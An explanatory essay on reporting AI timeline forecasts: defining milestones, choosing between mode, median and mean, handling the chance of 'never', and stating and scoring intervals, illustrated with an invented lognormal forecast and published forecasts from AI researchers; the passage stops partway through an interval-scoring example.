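# How AI timeline forecasts should report baselines, ranges and scenario weights

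## What a timeline forecast contains

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Some forecasters extrapolate trends in test scores, computing power or company revenue, some build mathematical models of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it, and others survey large numbers of researchers. Nobody knows the date, so a complete forecast is a probability distribution, which assigns a chance to every future year. The public usually gets only a single year or a phrase like "within the decade", which often leaves out information a reader would need.

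### The milestone

A timeline forecast gives a date for a milestone, which is a capability or event defined tightly enough that two people could agree on whether it had happened. The milestone most people name, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is too loosely defined on its own to meet that standard, so two people could agree on every fact about today's systems and still give dates years apart. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them offered a definition and that the field has no generally accepted test. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reported the same month that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions and is still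 ahead by others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates it to the first language models, which were clumsy but could address almost any subject. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to train on the whole internet first.

A predicted date is hard to check if the milestone isn't clearly defined. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define that phrase precisely before arguing that the prediction would probably fail.

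The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, largely gave up the word. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) keeps "AGI" as a loose label for a bundle of abilities and dates narrower things instead. Three of them recur in the group's forecasts:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** an AI good enough at programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
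- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** roughly, the point at which a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Each plain version also has a stricter one. For example, a TED-AI must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

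The choice of milestone matters even when the same people make all the forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive during 2027. They put the probability of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The headline "forecasters expect AGI in 2027" would be a fair summary of the first forecast but a doubtful one of the second.

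Small differences in how a question is worded can matter a great deal. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the answers should be close. But the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only those asked about occupations first answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Either difference could have affected the answers,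 though 69 years is a large gap for either to explain.

A good definition also specifies whether the milestone counts when a laboratory could build the system or when customers can buy it, and at what price. Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, instead requires "AGI" to be commercially available. The system must outperform a human professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and running it may cost at most five times the equivalent human labour. The milestone counts once more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. Other people use "timeline" for events that aren't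 capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists the time until some impact on the physical world, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone is dead.

### Two drawings of one distribution

Once the milestone is fixed, a forecaster can draw the distribution in two ways. The first is a probability density, a curve with dates along the bottom that is higher over dates when arrival is more likely. The area under the curve between two dates is the chance that the milestone arrives between them.

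The second drawing is the cumulative curve. Its height at any date is the chance that the milestone has arrived *by* that date, so it starts near zero and climbs. It can flatten but can't fall, because a milestone reached by one date has also been reached by every later date.

Both curves contain the same information. The height of the cumulative curve at any date is the total area under the curve by year up to that date. The chance of arrival during a given year is the amount the cumulative curve rises that year, so the curve by year is tallest where the cumulative curve is steepest. If the cumulative curve rises from 20% at the start of a year to 28% at the end, the chance of arrival during that year is 8%.

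The cumulative curve gives the forecast's percentiles. The 10th percentile is the date at which the curve reaches 10%, and the median is the date at which it reaches 50%.

A smooth curve can be based on very few numbers. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability (such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one) and fitted a cumulative curve through the three points. The formula they chose determines the curve between and beyond those points.

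### Never, and "if"

The never probability is the chance a forecaster gives to the milestone never arriving. The essay *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* gives two ways this could happen: an unrelated catastrophe comes first, or governments enforce an indefinite ban. If the never probability is 5%, the cumulative curve levels off at 95% instead of reaching 100%. The plain average arrival date also stops making sense, because some cases have no date to average.

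The probability that AGI never arrives is easy to confuse with the probability that it doesn't arrive by the end of the chart. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. That 6% includes the chance that AGI arrives later, so his probability that it never arrives is at most 6%.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts separately whether AGI would arrive and when. In April and May 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (half of 80%), and even odds come somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are rough because medians of separate answers don't multiply exactly. A reader who sees only "median 2050"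 will mistake it for even odds by 2050. The remaining 20% covers AGI never arriving, AGI arriving after 2100, and the panel failing to agree.

Many forecasts are also conditional. The November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the survey question about tasks assumed that science would continue undisrupted. To turn such a forecast into an unconditional one, a reader needs to know how likely the condition is to hold and what the dates would be if it did not. Zvi Mowshowitz says the dates move later if the laboratories or governments hold development back.

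Even careful forecasters can lose track of what their dates assume. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) stated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The update acknowledges that their supporting documents had previously implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none. They chose to assume no such slowdowns because they find the resulting forecast more informative than a guess at how much slowing will occur. That seems reasonable for readers deciding whether to slow AI development, but readers who only want to know when to expect the forecast milestone will get a date that is too early, by an amount that depends on politics.

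### Why the late side is longer

Most timeline distributions are right-skewed. The probability assigned to each year rises quickly to a peak and then falls over decades, so the curve has a long tail on the right, among the late dates.

A forecast can be wrong by more on the late side than on the early side, partly because a milestone that hasn't happened yet can't arrive before today. If the best guess is five years away, the milestone can arrive at most five years early, but there is no limit to how late it can be.

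A second reason for the skew is that equal mistakes about the pace of progress produce unequal mistakes about the date. Suppose the remaining work would take six years at the expected pace. If progress runs twice as fast, the work takes three years and the milestone comes three years early. If progress runs half as fast, the work takes twelve years and the milestone comes six years late. The AI Futures Project gives a related reason for the skew in its own model. Growth in computing power and in the research workforce slows in later years of the projection, so runs that are already late are delayed further.

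In the group's August 2026 forecasts for Automated Coder, the 90th percentile is much further from the median than the 10th percentile is. In the chart that Eli Lifland and colleagues published, Lifland's 10th percentile was June 2027, his median January 2030 and his 90th percentile October 2070, which leaves gaps of about two and a half years and nearly 41 years. Brendan Halstead's gaps were two years and 21 years. Kokotajlo, by far the most confident of the three, had gaps of ten months and 29 months. The November update, which puts Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, has since superseded all these dates.

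A forecast's probability distribution can take any shape. For example, someone who thinks that current methods will either succeed within five years or fail for a generation would draw one with two peaks.

### An invented forecast

The example here is an invented forecast, because real ones change every few months and rarely come with a formula, which makes them harder to do arithmetic on. It is unconditional and starts on 1 January 2027, for a precisely defined milestone that has not arrived by that date. The milestone has a 5% chance of never arriving. Otherwise, the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 6 years and a log standard deviation of 1.

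"Lognormal" means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the range around the median comes from multiplying and dividing rather than adding and subtracting. If the milestone arrives at all, a wait of less than 3 years (half the median) is as likely as a wait of more than 12 years (double the median), at about 24% each. The log standard deviation sets the width of the spread. A value of 1 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7, so if the milestone arrives, there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the wait is between 6 ÷ 2.7 and 6 × 2.7 years, which puts the arrival between early 2029 and the spring of 2043.

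The cumulative curve has a short formula. The chance that the milestone has arrived within *t* years is

0.95 × Φ(ln(*t* / 6)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard bell curve, which any spreadsheet can compute. For three years, ln(3/6) is −0.693, Φ of that is 0.244, and multiplying by 0.95 gives 23.2%.

| By 1 January | Years from the start | Chance that the milestone has arrived |
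|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 | 3.5% |
| 2029 | 2 | 12.9% |
| 2030 | 3 | 23.2% |
| 2033 | 6 | 47.5% |
| 2034 | 7 | 53.3% |
| 2037 | 10 | 66.1% |
| 2047 | 20 | 84.1% |
| 2077 | 50 | 93.4% |

The six-year row is 47.5% rather than 50% because the six-year median covers only the cases in which the milestone arrives. The curve crosses 50% a little later, during 2033. Subtracting neighbouring rows gives the probability for each calendar year, which is highest in 2029, at 23.2 − 12.9 = 10.3%. By 2046 it is only about 1% a year, but there are so many of these low-probability years that together they hold a good share of the total.

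### What people publish as a timeline

Very few people publish their full probability distribution. Someone who claims "a two-year timeline" in conversation could mean the most likely date, the median or an average. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* guesses that most people mean the median. Others give a range, such as "2027 to 2040", which could cover half of the forecaster's probability or nearly all of it.

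Some published dates come from a single run of a model. With every input set to its middle value, the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model reached "superhuman coder", a milestone similar to Automated Coder but somewhat stricter, in December 2031. The group's later forecasts have superseded that date. Other dates come from stories. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) narrated one possible course of events in detail. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

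A forecast can also be an average of survey answers. Grace and colleagues got their 2047 date by fitting a curve to each of 1,714 people's answers and taking the mean of the curves, so quite possibly none of them would have named that year.

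## Mode, median or mean: choosing a single date

Anyone who reduces a forecast to one date has to choose between the mode, median and mean. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* came out of confusion over this choice. Its author had at first taken "a two-year timeline" to refer to the average date (the mean), and a reader replied that they usually mean the most likely date (the mode). If the forecast is right-skewed, the mean can be many years later than the mode, with the median between them.

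The mode is the most likely date, where the year-by-year probability curve peaks. The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. The conditional mean is the average arrival date, counting only the cases in which the milestone arrives.

For a lognormal waiting time, all three have short formulas. If *m* is the median wait among the cases that arrive and *s* is the log standard deviation, then:

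- mode = *m* × exp(−*s*²)
- median = *m*
- mean = *m* × exp(*s*² / 2)

Here exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

The bell curve of the logarithms is symmetrical, so on the log scale all three summaries sit at the same point. They separate when we convert back to years. The median stays put, because half the cases are still on each side of it. The mean moves later, because the late cases are further from the median in years than the early ones are. The mode moves earlier, because a step of a given size on the log scale covers less time near the start, so the early probability is packed into fewer months and the curve is taller there. (The height of the curve at *t* years is proportional to (1/*t*) × exp(−(ln(*t*/*m*))² / 2*s*²), and it peaks where ln *t* = ln *m* − *s*².)

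In the invented forecast, *m* is 6 years, *s* is 1 and the never probability is 5%.

| Summary | Years from 1 January 2027 | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2.2 | March 2029 | 15% |
| Median, if the milestone arrives | 6.0 | January 2033 | 47.5% |
| Median, allowing for "never" | 6.4 | mid-2033 | 50% |
| Conditional mean | 9.9 | late 2036 | 66% |

A newspaper could truthfully report that this forecaster thinks 2029 is the most likely year, that they give even odds of the milestone arriving by mid-2033, or that their average date is late 2036. All three describe the same forecast, though the first sounds far more urgent than the last. The mode is especially easy to misread, because there is an 85% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the most likely date.

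The gaps grow quickly as the forecaster becomes less certain. Raising *s* from 0.5 to 1.5 moves the mode from September 2031 to August 2027 and the conditional mean from October 2033 to mid-2045, while the median among the cases that arrive stays at January 2033. So a forecaster who has only become less certain can have a most likely date several years earlier, and it will look as if they now expect AI sooner.

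The median, by contrast, can hide a real change of mind. In a December 2025 post by the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo kept his median where the group's model had put it but widened the distribution in both directions. He gave about a 9% chance to very fast developments by the end of 2026.

### Averages and "never"

The table gives a conditional mean because the invented forecast has a 5% chance of "never", which leaves it without an ordinary mean. If we treat "never" as a date infinitely far away, the mean is 0.95 × 9.9 years plus 0.05 × infinity, which is infinite. If we say those cases have no date, the mean is undefined. Any nonzero probability of "never", even one in a million, has the same effect.

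Assuming that the milestone arrives by some very late cut-off date produces a mean, but that mean depends mostly on the cut-off chosen. In the invented forecast, a cut-off 100 years after the start gives an average wait of 14.3 years, which means 2041. With the same beliefs about the milestone, a cut-off after 1,000 years gives an average wait of 59.4 years, which means 2086.

The conditional mean avoids the problem by leaving out the "never" cases, but then a reader can't tell how many there were. Suppose a second forecaster agrees with the first about everything except the probability of "never", which they put at 40%. Their conditional mean is still late 2036 and their mode is still March 2029, but their median is the autumn of 2042 instead of mid-2033. If the probability of "never" is above 50%, there is no median date, and the forecaster should report that they think the milestone will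 probably never arrive.

Even leaving aside the chance that the milestone never arrives, the mean depends heavily on very late arrival dates, the part of the forecast that people know least about. In the invented forecast, waits of more than 20 years make up about 11% of the cases in which the milestone arrives, but they contribute 42% of the conditional mean. Few forecasters have a considered view on whether a very late arrival would come in 2060 or 2090, yet the difference changes the mean but not the median.

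### Which errors count

A more formal way to choose between the mode, median and mean is to ask how bad it is to be wrong by a given amount. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out which single number a forecaster should give under each kind of penalty for error.

Squared error favours the mean. A ten-year error counts a hundred times as much as a one-year error, so the best date shifts towards the long tail to reduce the largest errors. The mean is the best date because the years of error on the early and late sides, weighted by probability, balance there.

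With absolute error, a miss of ten years is ten times as bad as a miss of one. Moving the guess one day later reduces the error by a day in every case where the milestone arrives after the guess and increases it by a day in every case where it arrives before. Moving later therefore reduces the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies after the guess, which makes the median the best guess. How far the late cases lie beyond the median doesn't affect this choice.

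In the invented forecast, if the milestone arrives, the median is off by 6.8 years on average, the conditional mean by 7.6 and the mode by 7.9. Choosing the median reduces the average error by about a year, but any single date has a large average error when the forecast is this wide.

The mode suits a hit-or-miss penalty, under which a guess is either close enough or a miss, and all misses are equally bad. The best guess depends on how close it has to be. In the invented forecast, if a guess must be within a year of the true date, the best guess is June 2029, with a 20% chance of success. If it must be within five years, the best guess is mid-2032, with a 67% chance. The mode, March 2029, is the best guess only when the tolerance is close to zero.

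Tolerance can also be a ratio instead of a fixed number of years. Gneiting cites a proposal from research on patient survival, where a prediction that someone has two months to live seems reasonably accurate if they die one to four months later. If the forecast can be off by a factor of two in either direction, the best guess in the invented forecast is a wait of six years. That is the median among the cases that arrive, and it is nearly four years later than the mode.

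A forecast of the mode can be hard to score. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching, 2021) describes a 2014 result that answered a question Gneiting had left open. For continuous quantities in general, no penalty can reward forecasters for reporting their exact mode. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) found that asking for a few other summaries and calculating the mode from them doesn't solve the problem. The problem disappears when the outcomes are whole numbers, such as calendar years, because a scorer can count how often the forecaster named the right one. So a forecaster who wants to publish a mode should give the most likely year, since the extra precision of a month, such as March 2029, isn't worthwhile.

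The median depends much less on how we measure error. It remains the best answer if we measure error in logarithms of years, or on any other scale that keeps the dates in the same order. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) still relies on this result, and on the matching one for the mean, to compare forecasts.

A good forecaster can score worse than a useless one if the penalty doesn't match the summary being reported. Gneiting showed this by simulating 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value, whose distribution was strongly right-skewed, like most AI timelines. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew exactly how the simulation produced the values and gave the true mean each day. Another, the "pessimist", knew nothing and gave 0.05 every time. The statistician had a much lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower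 average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97.

The statistician's only mistake was to answer a different question from the one the scorer had in mind. A forecaster with the same knowledge who gave the best answer for each penalty scored 0.86 on absolute error, for which the best answer is the median. Gneiting concluded that anyone who asks for a single number must either name the summary they want or announce the penalty in advance. People who ask "when do you think AGI will arrive?" usually do neither.

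### A date to plan by

In most practical decisions about AI, being early and being late are not equally bad. Suppose a government wants some safeguards to be ready before the milestone arrives. It loses one unit for each year they are ready too early, through upkeep and work it could have put off, and four units for each year they are late. What completion date should it aim for?

The argument about moving the guess by a day works here too. Let *p* be the chance that the milestone has arrived by the target date. If the government moves the target one day later, it saves a day of early upkeep in the cases where the milestone hasn't yet arrived, which have probability 1 − *p*. It adds a day of lateness, at four times the price, in the cases where the milestone has arrived. Moving the target later is worthwhile as long as

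1 × (1 − *p*) > 4 × *p*,

and the two sides are equal when *p* is one fifth. The government should therefore aim for the 20th percentile of the forecast. More generally, the right percentile is the cost of a year early divided by the sum of the two costs. Gneiting traces the result back to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961.

In the invented forecast, the 20th percentile comes after 2.7 years, in early September 2029, almost four years before the median. Aiming for the median instead would cost the government, on average, about 3 more years' worth of early upkeep, and aiming for the conditional mean would cost nearly 10 more. Aiming for the mode would cost hardly anything extra, but only because the mode happens to be the 15th percentile in this forecast.

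If the event never comes, safeguards are early by an infinite number of years, so we should count losses only up to some distant horizon, such as 2127. This kind of cut-off made the mean unreliable, but it doesn't affect the best target date, because moving the horizon changes the expected loss by the same amount for every target date before it.

Someone else could accept the same forecast and reasonably plan for a much later date. Suppose a medical school is deciding when to stop training radiologists. If closing the course a year too soon does four times as much damage as closing it a year too late, the school should plan for the 80th percentile, which is May 2043. The school and the government are using the same forecast, but if each published its planning date as "when we expect AGI", they would seem to disagree by nearly 14 years.

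The four-to-one ratio is invented, and real losses are rarely this simple. A year's delay might make no difference, or something irreversible might happen during that year. A plan can also have parts with different deadlines. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026) argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it works only when the crucial events happen in 2027. A planning date is useful for setting a deadline, but a fallback is still necessary.

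### A real distribution

Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast shows the same pattern as the invented one. It was for TED-AI, the AI Futures Project's term for AI that matches the top human experts. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that TED-AI would arrive by then. His median was December 2030, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

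Dividing the same forecast by United States presidential terms shows its shape more clearly. Kokotajlo's curve put 28% of the probability in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after that, and the remaining 24% after January 2037.

These figures also show that the "most likely" date depends on the length of the periods being compared. The most likely year was 2028, in the current presidential term, but the most likely term was the next one. Although the yearly probability fell after 2028, the next term's four fairly likely years had a higher combined probability than 2028 and the less likely years before it. Someone reporting a mode therefore has to give the length of the period as well as its date.

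The mode is still useful for choosing when to set a scenario, which has to happen in some particular year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the authors kept their scenario in 2027 after Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, partly because 2027 was still his most likely year and partly because changing it would have been annoying. But readers can mistake the year of the scenario for the year by which its authors expect the events to have happened. Newspapers have compared an old mode of Kokotajlo's with a newer median, as though the whole difference came from him changing his mind.

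### The median as the default

If a forecast can give only one date, the median is usually the best choice. A median of 2030 means "even odds by the end of 2030", which a reader could bet on. The median accounts for the probability that the milestone never arrives, and it doesn't depend on guesses about the far tail. A scorer can also check a series of medians against what happened, because about half of the milestones should arrive by their median dates if the forecaster is well calibrated and the cases are reasonably independent.

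The median is also already widely used. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* notes that the forecasting site Metaculus, the prediction market Manifold, the research institute Epoch AI and the AI Impacts survey explicitly give medians or other percentiles. A forecast that gives some other summary is harder to compare with these.

The main complaint against the median is that readers take it to mean a narrow window. Someone told that the median is four years away may well understand "in three to five years", and decide that the forecaster was wrong if the event hasn't happened after five. Kokotajlo's January forecast shows how mistaken that reading can be. His median was at an unremarkable point on the falling side of the curve, and more than half of his probability lay either before 2029 or after January 2037.

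The complaint about readers is right, or at least plausible, but it doesn't favour either of the other summaries. "Most likely in 2028" sounds at least as definite as "even odds by the end of 2030", and is further from what Kokotajlo thought would probably happen. A mean date sounds just as exact. Publishing all three might help some readers, and the Bank of England's quarterly Inflation Report has given the mean, median and mode of its forecasts, according to Heinrich-Mertsching. But readers would still learn little from three dates close to the middle about the chance of a very early or very late arrival.

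A better remedy is to give the date with its probability and add two more points from the cumulative curve. For example, Kokotajlo's January forecast gave TED-AI about a one-in-four chance of existing by the end of 2028, even odds by the end of 2030, and about a one-in-four chance of still not existing in early 2037. That sentence is short enough for a news report, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for a prediction of 2030.

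Those numbers are now out of date. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier. In November, Lifland and colleagues replaced those medians with a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. This is a range of probabilities for a fixed date, whereas a median is the date by which the probability reaches 50%. Because the range includes 50%, the median could be in 2027 or later, and a headline that gave a single year would have to choose between them without support from the November statement.

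## Ranges, intervals and tails

A single date doesn't show how sure a forecaster is, and a range shows this only if it comes with a probability. Suppose three forecasters all say that the milestone will arrive "between 2030 and 2040". The first holds the invented forecast, which gives a 51% chance of arrival between the start of 2030 and the start of 2040. The other two also give a 5% chance that the milestone never arrives, and the same median date if it does, but their spreads differ. The second forecaster uses a log standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, which raises the chance of arrival in the range to 81%. The third uses 1.5, which lowers it to 36%, so this forecaster thinks the milestone will probably arrive outside the range or not at all.

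The usual remedy is a central interval, which leaves the same probability on either side. An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so the forecaster gives a 10% chance to an earlier date and a 10% chance to a later date or never. A 50% interval runs from the 25th to the 75th, and a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th.

The word "central" is needed because many ranges hold the same probability. In the invented forecast, the central 50% interval runs from March 2030 to mid-2040, about ten years. The shortest range with a 50% chance runs from September 2027 to September 2033, which is six years. It looks more precise, but a reader given only that range couldn't tell that nearly all of the remaining probability falls after September 2033.

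### Unequal halves

These are the main percentiles of the invented forecast, allowing for the 5% chance of "never".

| Percentile | Years from 1 January 2027 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1.7 | September 2028 |
| 25th | 3.2 | March 2030 |
| 50th (median) | 6.4 | mid-2033 |
| 75th | 13.4 | mid-2040 |
| 90th | 30.3 | April 2057 |

The milestone has a 40% chance of arriving between the 10th percentile and the median, and the same chance of arriving between the median and the 90th percentile. The first interval lasts 4.7 years and the second 23.9, so the average probability per year is much lower in the second.

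This is why "plus or minus" doesn't work for most timelines. The 80% interval is nearly 29 years long, but writing it as "mid-2033, plus or minus 14 years" gives a range that starts in 2019, before the forecast was made, and ends about ten years too soon. It works much better to give a factor to multiply and divide by. "About six and a half years, give or take a factor of four" covers waits from 1.6 to 26 years, which hold 79% of the probability.

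### An upper end that never comes

The invented forecast has no complete 90% interval. Its 5th percentile is March 2028, but it has no 95th percentile because it gives a 5% chance to "never". A forecaster who writes "2028 to 2100" just to fill in a table has made up the second date. The upper end should read "no date", with the probability of "never" beside it.

The higher the probability a forecaster gives to "never", the fewer percentiles they can report as dates. The forecaster from the last section who put "never" at 40% has no date for the 75th or 90th percentile, but can still report a 10% chance by April 2029, a 50% chance by the autumn of 2042 and a 40% chance of never.

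An interval that excludes the "never" cases needs a label saying so, because excluding them can make its late end much earlier. In the invented forecast, which gives "never" a 5% chance, leaving those cases out moves the 90th percentile, the late end of the 80% interval, from April 2057 to August 2048. That is almost nine years earlier, while the early end barely changes.

Metaculus has a good convention for open-ended tails. It gives the dates of the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, then the probability beyond the last date on the question's scale. A past snapshot of Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), which is about the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students, gave March 2025, June 2026 and June 2028, with a 0.7% chance of a date after 2099. The scale for a similar Metaculus question, *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International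 Math Olympiad*, ended at the start of 2030, with 7.1% of the probability beyond it. The probability beyond the scale combines "late" with "never", so a forecaster with a view on "never" should still give it separately.

### How many numbers to give

A 50% interval is short and quick to test, but even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the outcome will fall outside it half the time. It also leaves out the earliest quarter of the probability, which may matter most to people preparing for AI. A 90% interval covers more but depends on the far tails, where forecasters have the least evidence. An 80% interval is a reasonable compromise, though the exact figure is arbitrary, and forecasters should always state which interval they are using.

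Adding the median to an interval gives a three-number report. In the invented forecast, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are 2030, 2033 and 2040, while the 10th, 50th and 90th are 2028, 2033 and 2057. Either set is correct, but the two would give readers quite different ideas of the late tail. A five-number report includes all of these dates, fits in one row of a table and lets a reader sketch most of the curve.

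Some forecasters give only two points, such as "20% by 2029, median 2040", which barely constrain the tail. If we start in January 2027 and fit a lognormal curve with a 20% chance by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2040, the 90th percentile is around 2250. If we instead add the same probability each year from 2029 until the total reaches 100%, the 90th percentile is 2054.

That pair of numbers, "20% by 2029, median 2040", also shows how two forecasts can get merged by accident. It comes from a November 2026 debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In the introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the host puts Erdil at around 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%, for an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. In the debate itself, Erdil gave 10–20% over the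 next three years, which runs to late 2029. His 2040 median is for full automation, a different milestone. The pair combines these two forecasts and rounds 10–20% up to 20%.

### Ord's argument for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that most people should stop choosing between short and long timelines and hold a distribution wide enough to include both.

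One argument for wide ranges starts from the disagreement among experts. Informed people gave median forecasts ranging from a couple of years away to about 20. Anyone with a narrow range has to believe that equally well-informed people who disagree have almost no chance of being right, yet when two equally well-informed people disagree, the other person is right about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person is in a good position to judge all of their evidence.

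Ord adds that many of these experts are themselves very unsure. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but in January 2026 his 80% interval for AI that matches top human experts ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their probability distributions overlapped substantially, and Ord thinks it would be reasonable for a reader to average the three.

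A large expert panel supports both parts of the argument. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in forecasts came from individual experts' own uncertainty and roughly half from disagreement between experts. If "variation" means variance, a forecast that weights every expert equally would have a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a typical expert's forecast.

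Ord's own median was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. The interval extends further on the late side even in ratios, because its early end is a quarter of his median wait and its late end is about eight times that wait. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview, he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

One weakness is that some of the disagreement may come from forecasting different milestones. Ord's "transformative AI" is, loosely, AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The other forecasts he compares are for remote work, expert-level ability and "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Differences that come only from the choice of milestone don't justify widening anyone's interval.

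Ord's argument also depends on treating the experts as equals, which would be harder to defend if one camp had been forecasting much better than the other. It gives readers a reason to keep a long tail but doesn't help them choose a median. Kokotajlo's January forecast, for example, was broad and still had a median of 2030.

### Likely and important are different things

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to Ord that he accepted the wide distribution but thought most people should still focus on short timelines, partly because he considered them fairly likely. At the time, he gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five. Taking other experts' views into account made his distribution a bit wider but didn't shift it much.

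The rest of Greenblatt's argument is about leverage, or how much difference a given amount of work makes. He argues that few people are ready for an early arrival, and that work is easier to aim at a near future because less will have changed by then. He also thinks that short timelines are more dangerous, and that most kinds of work achieve more where the danger is greater. Finally, he expects most work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks work aimed at long timelines tends to carry over less well if AI comes early.

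Ord had already accepted some of this. He wants governments and academics to hedge more against early arrival, and he agrees that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later. But he suspects that people who work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date. His example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have any effect. Ord gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

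A simple example shows what Ord and Greenblatt disagree about. Suppose one project helps only if AI arrives within five years, and another helps only if it arrives later. With Ord's one-in-five chance of early arrival, the early project has to do four times as much good when it works as the late one does to be equally worthwhile. With Greenblatt's 50%, which is for a different milestone, it has to do only as much. Now suppose the early project would also do half as much good as the late one if AI comes late. Then, even at Ord's odds, it has to do only twice as much good if AI comes early. This is why Greenblatt's point about work carrying over to longer timelines matters so much. He did find one counterargument appealing, that longer timelines may offer more leverage if much of the work should go into making a good future better rather than preventing disaster.

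None of these multipliers belongs in a forecast. Someone who spends 60% of a budget on early arrival may believe that its probability is 20%, and should publish the 20%. As with planning dates, mixing budget shares with probabilities makes it look as if people disagree about the facts. Ord notes that those who worry about AI say the world could be transformed within a few years, while more cautious people say that 10 to 20 years is more likely, and he believes both claims.

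The opposite mistake is to treat a wide range as permission to choose a convenient date inside it. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also think it's credible that it won't erupt.

### Testing a range

Coverage is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the true value. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of their 80% intervals should contain it. The misses should be split about equally between milestones that arrive before the interval and milestones that arrive after it. If nearly all of them arrive before it, the forecaster is predicting dates that are too late.

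Coverage alone is easy to game. A forecaster could say "between now and the year 3000" for eight questions out of ten and something absurd for the other two, and would score 80%. The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For an 80% interval, the score is

width + 10 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside),

and lower is better. The 10 comes from dividing 2 by the 20% of probability that the interval leaves out. For a 90% interval, the multiplier would be 20.

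Suppose a confident forecaster gives 2030 to 2034 (both from 1 January), a vague one gives 2027 to 2127, and a third gives the 80% interval from the invented forecast.

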